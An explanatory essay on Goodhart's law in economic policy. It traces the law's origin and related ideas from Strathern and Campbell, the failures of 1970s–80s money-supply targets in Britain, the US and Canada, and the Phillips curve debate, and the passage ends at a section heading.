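# Goodhart's law in economic policy: why steering an economy through inflation and other signals can fail once people adapt

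## Goodhart's law and the economics needed to follow it

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. It comes from British monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, and his co-author Andrew Crockett tried to show that the amount of money people want to hold is predictable. The monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973 undermined their attempt, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, a profile of Goodhart.

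Predictability mattered because a central bank that knows how much money people hold at each level of spending can hope to influence spending by controlling the amount of money. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart discussed its difficulties in a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975). In the abstract of the reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he described the experience since 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

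Goodhart remarked in passing at a conference that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". A statistical regularity is a pattern in past data, such as money and spending rising together. Pressure for control purposes means that an authority changes one in order to change the other. Goodhart said only that regularities "tend to" collapse, and he gave no conditions under which one would survive.

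Goodhart has since been modest about the remark. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he called it a humorous throwaway line that rested on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. He told an interviewer, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he was "better known for a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of serious articles. He also has an entry on the subject in the second edition of the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (Goodhart (2025), *Goodhart's law*).

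Countries that adopted money targets in the 1970s tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a defined total of cash and certain deposits) with the steadiest past link to incomes. By 1975 many of these links had broken. Goodhart accepted that an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust would have disturbed almost any relationship, but he noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen.

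That evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Picking the best performer out of several aggregates means picking partly on luck, which does not carry forward. The chosen aggregate would therefore tend to fall further short of its past performance than the others, even if nobody changed their behaviour. The timing also weakens the evidence. West Germany published its first money target only in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, so published targets had little time to do any damage before Goodhart spoke.

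Goodhart's entry also compares the law with the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so the old statistical relationships stop holding. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument and is "rather more general", because the authorities adapt too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it. They may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation by the firms they regulate, and then claim success. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, contrasts the two differently, describing the law as more pessimistic because Lucas left economists a way to keep forecasting, by building people's reactions into their models.

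### Strathern's measures and Campbell's indicators

Most people know the law in a different wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence, restating a remark by Keith Hoskin. Her paper, *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern 1997), was about the audit of British universities, not monetary policy. People still misattribute the sentence to Goodhart, as Huw van Steenis (2026) did in a *Financial Times* column for Goodhart's ninetieth birthday.

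The two claims overlap, but Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two variables, while Strathern's concerns one variable and what it stands for. A central bank's count of deposits can stay perfectly accurate while its relationship with spending breaks down, which is Goodhart's case. Examination grades fit Strathern's sentence better, because the harder a university works to raise them, the less they reveal about which students are stronger. The difference matters for a central bank that targets inflation itself. Strathern's wording would give reason to doubt the price index, whereas Goodhart's raises the narrower question of which past relationship the bank relies on to move prices.

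The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point before Goodhart. He took a version of his paper to a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and it appeared as Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. He proposed that the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had never committed, which raised the clearance rate but made justice worse.

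In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) wrote that Campbell and then Goodhart noticed the problem independently. Campbell clearly anticipated the popular sentence about measures and targets, but he did not propose the claim that matters for economic policy, which is that a correlation between two economic variables would break down when a government relied on it.

### What a central bank steers by

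A central bank sets an **instrument**, a variable it controls directly, which today is mainly a short-term interest rate. It uses the instrument to pursue a **goal**, such as stable prices or full employment, that it cannot set itself. In the lecture *Monetary management in the United Kingdom* (1970), the Governor of the Bank of England named four goals that every British government since the Second World War had accepted: full employment, growth, relatively stable prices and external balance, which roughly means that the country can meet its payments abroad.

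A change in interest rates takes a long and uncertain time to affect prices and jobs, so officials look for variables they can observe or influence sooner. An **indicator** is a variable they watch for information, such as firms' hiring plans or house prices, without trying to bring it to a particular value. An **intermediate target** is a variable they try to bring to a particular value, but only as a means to their goal. The standard example is the growth of a monetary aggregate. In the Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), the Governor described a shift of emphasis towards the monetary aggregates.

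Goodhart's law describes what can happen when a variable moves from one of these roles to another. Suppose faster money growth has usually come before faster inflation. While officials use money growth as an indicator, a sharp rise leads them to examine the economy more closely and perhaps raise interest rates. If they then promise to hold money growth to 8% a year and put pressure on banks whenever it runs higher, banks and their customers have a reason to move funds into accounts that the official total leaves out. Money growth may then be exactly 8% while spending continues as before.

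The New Zealand economist Brian Easton thinks that intermediate targets have a poor record and that authorities often drop them. He would keep collecting the same statistics and evaluate them intelligently, in effect turning targets back into indicators (*Notes on Targeting*, 2023). This would protect the statistics only partly. If officials raise interest rates every time an indicator passes some level, people will learn the pattern, and the indicator will be under pressure even if nobody calls it a target.

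### Money terms and real terms

The relationships that failed in the 1970s linked money to **nominal** income. Nominal quantities are measured in the pounds or dollars of the day. **Real** quantities are adjusted for price changes, so they track the goods and services that money buys. **Inflation** is the rate at which prices in general are rising, usually over a year. If a country's income grows by 7% in money terms while prices rise by 5%, its people can buy only about 2% more than before. Central banks work on the nominal side of the economy, but much of what governments want from them is on the real side, above all jobs.

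The **real wage** is pay divided by the price level. If a worker's pay rises by 5% and prices rise by 2%, the real wage rises by 2.9%, because 1.05 ÷ 1.02 is about 1.029. If prices rise by 6% instead, the real wage falls by 0.9%, because 1.05 ÷ 1.06 is about 0.991. Subtracting inflation from the pay rise gives approximate answers of plus 3% and minus 1%, which are close enough for most purposes.

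The worker and employer do not know next year's inflation when they sign, so they rely on **expected inflation**, the rate they think will hold over the life of the agreement. Inflation therefore has two different effects, depending on whether they expected it.

| Agreed pay rise | Inflation both sides expected | Inflation that followed | Real rise they expected | Real rise that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
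| 5% | 2% | 2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 2% | 6% | 2.9% | −0.9% |
| 9.1% | 6% | 6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

In the middle row, the worker loses and the employer gets cheaper labour, though neither planned it. In the bottom row, inflation is just as high, but the two sides allowed for it when they settled on 9.1%, so the real wage is the same as it would have been at 2% inflation. The gap between expected and actual inflation is what changes the real wage here.

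The same arithmetic applies to loans. If a central bank sets its interest rate at 5% and borrowers expect 2% inflation, the real rate is about 3%. If they expect 6% inflation, the real rate is about minus 1%, which encourages them to borrow. The effect of the bank's rate therefore depends on expectations that the bank cannot set and can observe only indirectly, through surveys and bond prices.

### Why a regularity fails

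In each of these failures, a correlation held for years, then disappeared after a government acted on it. This pattern can have at least three different causes.

The relationship a policy relies on may never have been causal. Steele's example is a correlation between sales of wedding rings and births a year or so later. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying. Steele offers this as an illustration of Goodhart's law and stresses that the correlation is not spurious. He is right that it is no accident, and a pram maker could use it to forecast demand. But ring sales don't cause births. The decision to marry leads to both, and the policy doesn't change that decision. The ordinary warning that correlation does not imply causation is enough to explain this case.

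The problem is more troubling when the relationship was causal and depended on how people behaved under the old policy. Steele quotes Goodhart as saying that past relationships "depended on the particular kind of policy aim pursued by the authorities". In the pay deal example, when prices rise faster than both sides expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, which gives employers a reason to hire. This effect is real, but it depends on both sides having expected 2%, which was sensible while policy was delivering about 2%. If a government aims for 6% every year to get the extra hiring, both sides will come to expect it. Even if nobody cheats and every statistic is accurate, pay deals will before long come in at 9.1% and the reason to hire will be gone.

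Gaming is a different problem, because the underlying relationship survives. Easton describes hospitals with a target for emergency department waiting times, where ambulances hold patients outside, before the official wait begins. Patients wait just as long, and shorter waits are still good for them, but the recorded wait no longer reflects the actual wait. Starting the clock when the ambulance arrives would partly fix this, whereas better statistics would not help the government that was counting on 6% inflation.

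Real episodes can mix these. A bank that moves deposits out of the official money total may be avoiding a control, offering its customers an account they prefer, or quite possibly both. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) also distinguished several failures that share the name, and suspected that wide use had made it ambiguous. The remedy depends on the cause, so a policymaker who mistakes a change in behaviour for gaming may spend years tightening definitions without solving the problem.

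The next three mechanisms are the switch to substitutes, the effect of a policy that people have come to expect, and the tendency to give less weight to price signals that inflation has made noisy. The three after that are successful policies that hide a relationship which still holds, published forecasts that change what they describe, and promises that fail because nobody believes them.

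## Money-supply targets in the 1970s and 1980s

Governments that set money targets relied on an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

M × V = P × Y

In the equation M × V = P × Y, M is the stock of money, P is the price level and Y is a year's real output, so P × Y is the year's total spending in money terms. V is velocity, defined as that spending divided by the stock of money. If people hold £100 billion of money and spend £300 billion in a year, velocity is 3. The equation is true by definition, so economists can use it to make predictions only if they add a claim about how velocity behaves.

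Monetary targeting also assumed that velocity is stable. Stein's *Can the Central Bank Achieve Price Stability?* gives a stable and reliable relationship between money and prices as the rationale for monetary targeting. If velocity stays at 3, a central bank that wants spending to grow by 8% only needs money to grow by 8%. If velocity changes, the bank can hit its money target and still miss its goal for spending.

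| | Money | Velocity | Spending | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | £100bn | 3.00 | £300bn | |
| Next year, velocity unchanged | £108bn | 3.00 | £324bn | 8% |
| Next year, velocity up 5% | £108bn | 3.15 | £340bn | 13.4% |
| Next year, velocity down 5% | £108bn | 2.85 | £308bn | 2.6% |

In the last row, if prices still rise by 5%, real output falls by about 2%, even though the central bank has done what it promised.

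The policy can work even when velocity changes, as long as the central bank can predict the changes and allow for them when it sets the target. Velocity reflects how much money people want to hold for each pound they spend, which depends partly on the interest they give up by holding it. Economists tried to predict these holdings with a **money-demand equation**, using people's incomes, prices and interest rates. Once people find something else to hold in place of money, or new reasons to hold more of it, the equation fails and the central bank can no longer predict how a given rate of money growth will affect spending.

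### Britain frees its banks

Until 1971 the British authorities put ceilings on bank lending, and the main banks agreed among themselves what interest to pay and charge. Research on data from the 1960s appeared to show a reliable link between incomes and M3, a broad aggregate made up of cash and UK residents' bank deposits. It also suggested that moderate changes in interest rates could keep M3 under control. Fforde, an adviser to the Governor of the Bank of England, recalls in *Setting monetary objectives* how attractive these findings were to officials who already wanted to get rid of the ceilings.

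In September 1971 the British authorities introduced Competition and Credit Control. The reform ended the ceilings on bank lending and the banks' agreement on interest rates, and required every bank to hold certain liquid assets worth at least 12.5% of its main sterling deposits. Banks could now agree to a loan first and then raise the money by offering whatever interest rate would attract large deposits from companies and other institutions. In 1973 their lending to the private sector grew by 33% and M3 by 28%. M1, which counts only cash and current accounts, grew by less than 6%.

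Some of the growth in M3 had nothing to do with spending. Overdraft rates adjusted slowly, so when market rates jumped, a large company could borrow on overdraft and deposit the money back at a higher rate. This practice, which bankers called round tripping, added to loans, deposits and M3.

Fforde writes that the equations from the 1960s "proved useless once the banking reforms of 1971 had taken effect". The equations described customers who faced lending ceilings and a cartel, and the reforms removed both. Officials had acted on a statistical relationship and thereby destroyed the conditions it depended on. This is close to what Goodhart had in mind, although Britain did not yet have a target for M3 or any other measure of money.

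A monetarist could reply that M3 gave a good warning in 1973, since inflation was above 20% by the middle of 1975. Fforde accepts that much higher inflation followed, but he gives weight to the rise in energy prices and to a pay policy that partly linked wages to prices. With an oil shock in between, we can't tell from one episode how much of the inflation came from money.

### The corset

In December 1973 the authorities brought back direct control in a new form, the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the corset. It was in force until February 1975, and again from November 1976 to August 1977 and from June 1978 to June 1980. The Bank of England's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, describes how it worked and how banks and their customers got round it.

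The scheme limited how fast each bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow. A bank that exceeded its limit had to lodge part of the excess at the Bank of England, where it earned no interest. The proportion was 5% for a small excess, then 25%, then 50%. If a bank in the top band took in another £100 of deposits at 15% interest, it had to lodge £50 and could lend only the other £50. It would have needed to charge 30% on that loan just to pay the depositor's interest.

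Few borrowers would pay 30%, but companies still wanted credit and others still had cash to place. The way round went like this:

1. A company asks for a loan of £1 million, and its bank is already at its limit.
2. The bank suggests that the company issue a bill instead, which is a promise to pay £1 million on a set date, usually a few months away. The bank guarantees the bill for a fee.
3. Another company, which would otherwise have put its spare cash on deposit at the bank, buys the bill. With the guarantee, the bill is about as safe as a deposit and about as easy to turn back into cash.
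4. The borrower spends the money as it had planned.

The bank has taken no deposit, so neither the controlled total nor M3 includes the transaction. In the identity, measured M is lower than it would have been and measured V is higher, though nobody has changed what they buy.

Analysts called the bills held outside the banking system the "bill leak". It grew under each corset and shrank afterwards. It rose from about £350 million to £500 million during the first corset and from £320 million to £430 million during the second, then fell to £150 million. Under the third it reached nearly £2,700 million, and it dropped below £500 million after abolition. Judging from the Bank's other figures, the peak was about 5% of broad money, which exceeded the four-point width of the government's target ranges by then.

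Bills were the most visible way around the scheme, but banks could also shift lending to the discount houses, which dealt in short-term debt and were outside it. Small banks, which were exempt, grew unusually fast during the third corset. Banks also prepared for the scheme's return by building up deposits, because a bank with more deposits would have a higher starting point when the limits came back. Between July 1977 and June 1978, while the scheme was suspended, the deposits it applied to grew by 21%, compared with 14% for broad money. The authorities responded by backdating the starting point for the third corset to the previous winter.

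The authorities could have added the bills to the official money total. City analysts already did so, and their adjusted figures were widely quoted. But the Bank thought that controlling the bills too would move the business somewhere harder to see, such as direct loans between companies. It doubted that the authorities could directly restrict money, however defined, without people switching to close substitutes. It accepted that a temporary control can have a real effect, because a new market takes time and money to set up. The corset also seems to have done more than change the figures, by making banks bid less aggressively for large deposits.

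In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, the restrictions on moving money out of the country, and this led to the end of the corset in June 1980. Without the controls, British residents could hold and borrow sterling at banks abroad. The Governor asked British banks not to book business offshore to avoid the corset, but he did not have the same influence over foreign banks.

Business that had left the banks now came back. In the month to mid-July the bill leak shrank by £1,000 million and private deposits rose by £3,000 million. The targeted aggregate, £M3 (M3 without foreign-currency deposits), grew by more than 5% in that month and more than 7% in three months. Officials had expected a smaller jump, and they had great difficulty telling returning business from new monetary growth. The timing was awkward because the government had staked its reputation on £M3 three months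 earlier.

### The Medium-Term Financial Strategy

Britain had published money targets since July 1976, when the Labour Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced that M3 should grow by about 12% over the year. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, gives the view of a junior economist who joined the Bank in 1978. An internal note of 1977 recorded a failed search for a simple equation for the demand for M3. Hotson argues that the targets' real purpose was to restrain government borrowing and calm the financial markets, and that they did not rest on any such equation. Broad money suited that purpose because, as a matter of accounting, its growth equals government borrowing, less the debt sold to the public outside the banks, plus bank lending and flows from abroad. A money target therefore gave the Chancellor an argument against ministers who wanted to spend more.

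If Hotson is right, Britain in the late 1970s is a poor example of Goodhart's law, because a government that isn't relying on a regularity loses little when it breaks down. Fforde's account differs slightly, in that he mentions later research that allowed for the upheaval of 1971. People took it to show that controlling M3 over several years would reliably bring inflation down, and the Conservative government elected in May 1979 built its policy on that belief.

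In March 1980 the Chancellor, Sir Geoffrey Howe, launched the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, which committed the government to slowing money growth step by step over four years to reduce inflation. Howe told Parliament that money growth would fall to around 6% by 1983–84, half the rate in the year before his speech (Hansard, 1980). The table compares the original plan, as Hotson describes it, with the ranges the government set when each year arrived.

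| Year | £M3 range planned in March 1980 | Range set for the year | Growth of £M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 7–11% | Above the range |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 6–10% | Above the range |
| 1982–83 | 5–9% | 8–12% | Within the range |
| 1983–84 | 4–8% | 7–11% | Within the range |

£M3 growth was within the target range in the last two years because the government had raised the range by three percentage points. It would have missed the original targets every year.

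The first overshoot was the serious one. In the three months after the corset ended, £M3 grew by as much as the bottom of the target range allowed for a full year. Following the target strictly would have meant raising interest rates, which were already at 17%. But output was falling steeply, unemployment was rising fast, and the pound was so strong that exporters were in trouble. The government cut the rate to 16% in July 1980, to 14% in November and to 12% the following March. Hotson recalls that the Governor, Gordon Richardson, compared the situation to seeing frost on the ground and in the trees while the thermometer shows warm weather, which means the thermometer is probably broken.

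Howe told Parliament in February 1981 that the overshoot was partly due to the end of the corset (Hansard, 1981). In his Budget speech a fortnight later, he hoped that the special factors would not recur but admitted that "we cannot be certain that they were the only causes" (Hansard, 1981). There were other causes, and Fforde lists several. Households saved much more of their income and put a good part of these savings into bank deposits. Companies borrowed from banks because years of high and erratic inflation had destroyed the market for long-term fixed-rate bonds. In 1981 the big banks moved into mortgages, which had been the business of building societies. Each of these changes raised £M3 for a given amount of spending, so velocity fell.

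Inflation fell as the strategy intended, from a peak of 22% in the year to May 1980 to 13% by January 1981, even though £M3 was far above its target range. Inflation averaged under 5% in 1983. A defender of the targets could say that money affects prices with a delay of around two years, but the overshoot of 1980–81 should then have pushed inflation up in 1982 and 1983. Tight policy had reduced inflation through high interest rates, a strong pound and a severe recession, but £M3 had been close to useless as a measure of how tight policy was.

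From 1982 the target range applied to three aggregates. Hansard (1982) records Howe extending it to M1 and to PSL2, a wider measure that included building society deposits. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1983) gives a range of 7–11% for all three in the following year. Officials had to consider three aggregates and the exchange rate, so they were using their judgement again. The Conservative politician Ian Gilmour joked that monetary policy had become "the uncontrollable in pursuit of the indefinable". The government suspended the £M3 target in October 1985, then tried a much higher range of 11–15% and overshot that too. In March 1987 it set no target for broad money.

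Fforde saw some value in the money target. He argued that a government could hardly have announced in 1980 how much unemployment it was prepared to accept, and that the target let it commit to lower inflation without doing so. This defence is political, so it would hold even if £M3 had no stable relationship with any other economic variable.

### The United States and Canada

In the United States, money-demand equations became unreliable before money-supply targets began. From about 1974, people held noticeably less money than equations fitted to earlier data predicted, and economists called the shortfall "missing money". Congress nevertheless required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to announce targets from 1975. The first target range for M1 growth was 5–7.5%.

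Friedman and Kuttner (1996), in *A Price Target for U.S. Monetary Policy?*, tested whether the money targets that the Federal Reserve had to publish influenced its policy. They estimated how its interest rate responded to M1 after allowing for inflation and unemployment. They used the M1 figures that officials had at the time, since later revisions changed both the numbers and the definition. Between 1975 and 1986, when M1 was 1% above the midpoint of its target range, the interest rate was on average about half a percentage point higher than inflation and unemployment alone would explain. The estimate is only marginally statistically significant, but it suggests that the targets did influence policy. From October 1979, the Federal Reserve also changed its daily operations to control the money supply more closely.

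The meaning of M1 then changed. From the start of 1981, banks across the country could pay interest on chequing accounts, and people moved savings into them. The Federal Reserve set separate targets for two versions of M1, M1-A and M1-B, for 1980 and 1981, then renamed M1-B as M1 in 1982. The velocity of M1 had risen fairly steadily since the Second World War, but it fell in 1982. The Federal Reserve stopped setting an M1 target after 1986 and said in 1993 that it had "downgraded" its targets for broader measures of money. Congress never repealed the reporting requirement, so the Federal Reserve kept reporting ranges for money growth but avoided the word "target".

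The Bank of Canada began setting targets for M1 in 1975 and dropped them in 1982, after Canadians had moved money out of ordinary current accounts and into new kinds of account. Its Governor, Gerald Bouey, reputedly said that the bank had not abandoned the monetary aggregates but that they had abandoned it.

### Did the targets cause the breakdown?

Goodhart's law is one explanation for these changes in velocity. The alternative is that velocity would have changed even without the targets. Governments were deregulating their banks, computers were making it cheaper to move money between accounts, and oil shocks and high inflation had made it expensive to leave money in accounts that paid no interest. Friedman and Kuttner concluded that unstable money demand was the main reason M1 and the broader aggregates lost their predictive value, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because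 both are explanations of why money demand was unstable.

The order of events counts against Goodhart's law. British money-demand equations failed after the reform of 1971, five years before the first published target, and American ones were failing by 1974. Officials may have been trying to control the money supply before they announced any targets. Healey wrote in his memoirs that the Bank and the Treasury had worked to undisclosed targets since 1973. Even so, the British breakdown came two years before those targets, so it fits the law only if the 1971 reform itself counts as pressure for control purposes.

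Goodhart's evidence was that the aggregates chosen as targets seemed to break down most. Britain's experience partly supports him. Hotson reports that equations for M1, which was not a target in the 1970s, stayed reasonably stable through most of the decade, while those for M3 failed. Some officials at the Bank wanted to switch, and Fforde describes "road-to-Damascus conversions to M1" among his colleagues, which soon wore off. The Bank was probably right to hesitate, because by 1982 one of its economists had concluded that the M1 equations, too, were "useless for policy". M1 became a target in the same year, which is consistent with Goodhart's law, but Hotson attributes the failure to structural changes such as interest on current accounts. Banks were competing for customers and would have done so whatever the government was targeting.

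According to Hotson, the Bank's most reliable equation predicted the demand for banknotes from consumer spending. The Bank's printing works used it to plan production, but nobody used it for policy, which, given Goodhart's law, might explain why it lasted. It would have been a poor policy tool anyway. People draw out more notes because they are spending more, so controlling the number of notes would have meant steering the whole economy's spending. Fforde pointed out that this was absurd when the aim was to control spending.

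Formal tests of Goodhart's law are scarce. Takeda and Ueda (2005), in *Uncovering the Goodhart's Law*, searched an index of economics papers and found that the latest one with the law in its title was Evans (1985), *Money, Output and Goodhart's Law*, on the American experience. Takeda and Ueda studied Japan, where velocity swung widely in the early 1970s and the central bank began to emphasise money growth in 1975. They built a model economy in which people need cash for some purchases and can use credit for others, and ran it with two versions of the central bank's behaviour between 1968 and 1995. In one, the bank follows a single rule throughout. In the other, it switches between targeting money growth and not targeting it.

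When policy in the model switched between rules, velocity varied as much as it had in Japan (a standard deviation of 0.19 in both). With a single rule it hardly varied (0.03). Takeda and Ueda conclude that the evidence "weakly" supports Goodhart's law, but the support may be weaker than that. Their model did not reproduce the long decline in Japanese velocity, and its money growth was far steadier than Japan's. Their way of identifying targeting is also a problem, because in the regime they label as targeting money, the estimated interest rate is lower when money grows faster. A central bank trying to bring money back to target would raise the rate, and Friedman and Kuttner took a higher interest rate as their sign that the Federal Reserve was using its targets. The Japanese result may show that changes in policy make velocity less stable, but it doesn't show that targeting money does.

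Another possibility is that the relationship between money and spending never broke, and that central banks were measuring money badly. The official aggregates add up their components, so £1 in a savings account counts the same as £1 in cash. Divisia aggregates give more weight to the kinds of money that people use for payments. In *Money and Output*, Belongia and Ireland (2015) found that changes in the American money supply were still associated with changes in output in recent data, most clearly when they used Divisia measures. This finding challenges the view that money stopped mattering in 1980, but it is less of a challenge to Goodhart, because the Federal Reserve never targeted a Divisia aggregate and he would expect an untargeted aggregate to keep its relationship with spending.

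West Germany and Switzerland are the hardest cases for Goodhart's law to explain. Both had money-supply targets by 1975 and kept some form of them until the late 1990s. If pressure for control were enough to destroy a statistical relationship, more than twenty years of targets should have done so. Yet in Hotson's view, the Swiss central bank could argue with some justification in the late 1970s that its equations for narrow money were reasonably stable. Both countries did see some substitution. The Bank of England noted, for example, that heavy reserve requirements had driven some West German banking business abroad. But neither country went through a reform as abrupt as Britain's in 1971, and both had lower inflation, so their residents had less reason to look for new places to keep their money.

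Central banks were also under less pressure to hit their numbers than the word "target" suggests. The German central bank, the Bundesbank, missed its target in roughly half of the years and explained why, and the Swiss set theirs aside in 1978 when the franc rose too far. Neither routinely forced the published number back into line regardless of the consequences. Britain did apply that kind of force with the corset, which provides the strongest evidence for Goodhart's law because the substitutes grew when the authorities imposed the control and shrank when they lifted it. Where a central bank merely announced a range and adjusted interest rates, deregulation and inflation explain most of the change in velocity, and the targets may have added little.

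## Surprise inflation and employment

The British money equations of the 1960s failed within about ten years. In 1958, the economist A. W. Phillips had published a relationship between pay and unemployment that looked much more reliable, because it seemed to have held in Britain for nearly a century.

Phillips began from ordinary supply and demand. When few people are out of work, employers bid against each other for staff and wages rise quickly. When many are out of work, wages fall only slowly, because workers resist pay cuts. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, plotted wage growth against unemployment for each year from 1861 to 1913. The points were scattered, partly because wages rose faster when unemployment was falling than when it was rising. To even this out, he sorted the years into six bands by their unemployment rate,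 averaged each band and fitted a curve to the six averages:

y + 0.9 = 9.638 × x^(−1.394)

Here y is the annual percentage growth of wages and x is the percentage of workers unemployed. At 2% unemployment, the equation gives wage growth of 2.8%. At 5%, wages hardly rise, and at 10%, they fall by about 0.5%. With a few exceptions, the data from 1913 to 1957 also lay near the curve.

Phillips allowed for one kind of exception to his curve from the start. In his example, he calculated that a rise in import prices of more than about 13% a year would push up the cost of living enough to raise wages whatever the unemployment rate. Import prices rose by 12.5% in 1862, probably because of the American Civil War, and wages rose that year and the next by more than his curve would suggest.

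### The menu of 1960

The American economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow looked for a similar curve in US data in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* (1960). They found "points all over the place", but they thought that most years outside the 1930s and the First World War followed a pattern. They also thought the curve had shifted. Early in the century, manufacturing wages had stopped rising when unemployment reached 4% or 5%, but after 1946 it seemed to take more like 8%.

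They then converted wage growth into inflation. If output per worker grows by 2.5% a year, wages can grow at the same rate without raising the cost of each item, so only wage growth above that rate raises prices. They guessed that stable prices would require unemployment of about 5.5%, and that unemployment of 3% would bring inflation of about 4.5%. They called the resulting diagram a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability. According to Vansteenberghe's *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), the historian of economics Kevin Hoover has since shown that they ran no regression to produce it.

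Samuelson and Solow warned that the menu applied only to the next few years and that policy itself "might cause it to shift in a definite way". Keeping demand low might improve the menu by lowering people's expectations of inflation. It might also make the menu worse by leaving workers unemployed for so long that they became hard to employ. If a government chose more inflation, they thought, years of rising prices would change attitudes and expectations in ways that favoured further inflation. But they did not accept that inflation had to accelerate, writing that "it may be that creeping inflation leads only to creeping inflation".

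### Friedman and Phelps

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps independently argued that inflation could not stay low if a government used it to hold unemployment down. In *The Role of Monetary Policy*, Friedman (1968) wrote that Phillips's analysis had "a basic defect" because it did not distinguish between nominal and real wages. Supply and demand for labour determine the real wage, so when people expect inflation, nominal wages can rise quickly even in a labour market with no shortage of workers.

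Friedman gave a fuller version in a 1974 lecture, which appears in Friedman and Goodhart (2003), *Money, Inflation and the Constitutional Position of the Central Bank*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Prices have been stable and everyone expects them to stay that way. The government then increases spending, for example through faster money growth, and both wages and prices begin to rise by 2% a year.
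2. Workers see their own pay rise straight away but take longer to notice that prices in general are rising. They take the 2% for a real increase, and more of them accept jobs.
3. Each employer pays most attention to the price of its own product. That price is rising, so labour looks cheap compared with what the firm can sell, and the firm hires more people.
4. Unemployment falls.
5. Workers and employers gradually realise that all prices are rising by 2%. Workers want an extra 2% to cover it and employers can afford to pay it. The real wage they both expect returns to its old level, and so does unemployment, but inflation is still 2%.
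6. If the government wants to reduce unemployment again, it needs inflation above 2%.

Workers and employers can both believe they are getting better terms because they compare the wage with different prices. This mechanism differs slightly from the pay deal signed before inflation rises, where the worker loses and the employer gains. The American economist Irving Fisher described something close to the pay deal in 1926. He observed that when prices rise, a firm's receipts rise at once while contracts hold many of its costs fixed, so employment increases for a time. Both mechanisms raise employment only when people did not expect the inflation.

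Friedman called the unemployment rate to which the economy returns the **natural rate of unemployment**. At this rate, inflation equals what people expected. He did not mean that the rate was desirable or fixed. It depends on such things as how easily workers can learn of vacancies and move to them, so a government can lower it by removing obstacles in the labour market, but can't lower it permanently with inflation.

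Conversely, unemployment rises when inflation is lower than people expected, even if it is still high. Friedman's example was Brazil, where people had come to expect inflation of more than 75% a year. When the government brought it down to about 45%, unemployment rose sharply at first, because wages were still rising faster than prices. Inflation of 45% would have been an enormous stimulus in a country where people expected stable prices.

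Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, reached much the same result but drew a less restrictive conclusion for policy. In his model, a government can lower unemployment for a while by accepting permanently higher inflation. Whether it should depends on how much weight it gives to the present compared with the future. Phelps faulted the conventional approach for picking the best point on this year's curve without considering next year's.

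Economists also disagree about whether the temporary gain is worth having. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) compares it to tricking someone into a job they would otherwise have turned down, which does them no favour. That comparison is fair if everyone without a job at the natural rate has chosen not to take one. But in Phelps's model, some of these people want work and can't find it because their skills or location do not match the vacancies, so a little extra employment makes society better off even though it depends on a mistake.

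### Ten years of the trade-off

Economists usually write the argument as an equation, the expectations-augmented Phillips curve:

inflation = expected inflation − a(u − u*)

In this equation, u is the unemployment rate, u* is the natural rate, and a is how many percentage points inflation rises above expectations for each point that unemployment is below the natural rate. If a is 0.5, the natural rate is 5% and unemployment is 3%, then inflation is one point higher than people expected, because 0.5 × 2 = 1.

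The result over several years depends on how people form their expectations. Under **adaptive expectations**, people forecast inflation from its past rates. In the simplest version, they expect last year's rate to continue. In the table, inflation starts at 2%. The government holds unemployment at 3% for five years and then has to accept 7% to reverse the resulting rise in inflation.

| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation |
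|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| 6 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 7 | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 9 | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| 10 | 7% | 3% | 2% |

Unemployment averages 5% over the ten years, the same as if the government had done nothing, and inflation averages 4.5% instead of 2%. The government could instead stop after year 5 and let unemployment return to 5%, which is the choice Phelps had in mind. It would then keep the benefit of five years of lower unemployment, but inflation would stay at 7%.

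If people adjust more slowly, the same gain in employment brings less inflation. Suppose they revise their forecast by only half of last year's error. With unemployment at 3%, inflation is still one point above what they expect each year, but their expectations rise by only half a point a year, so inflation is 5% in year 5 instead of 7%. Inflation still rises for as long as unemployment is below 5%, but more slowly.

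### A policy people know about

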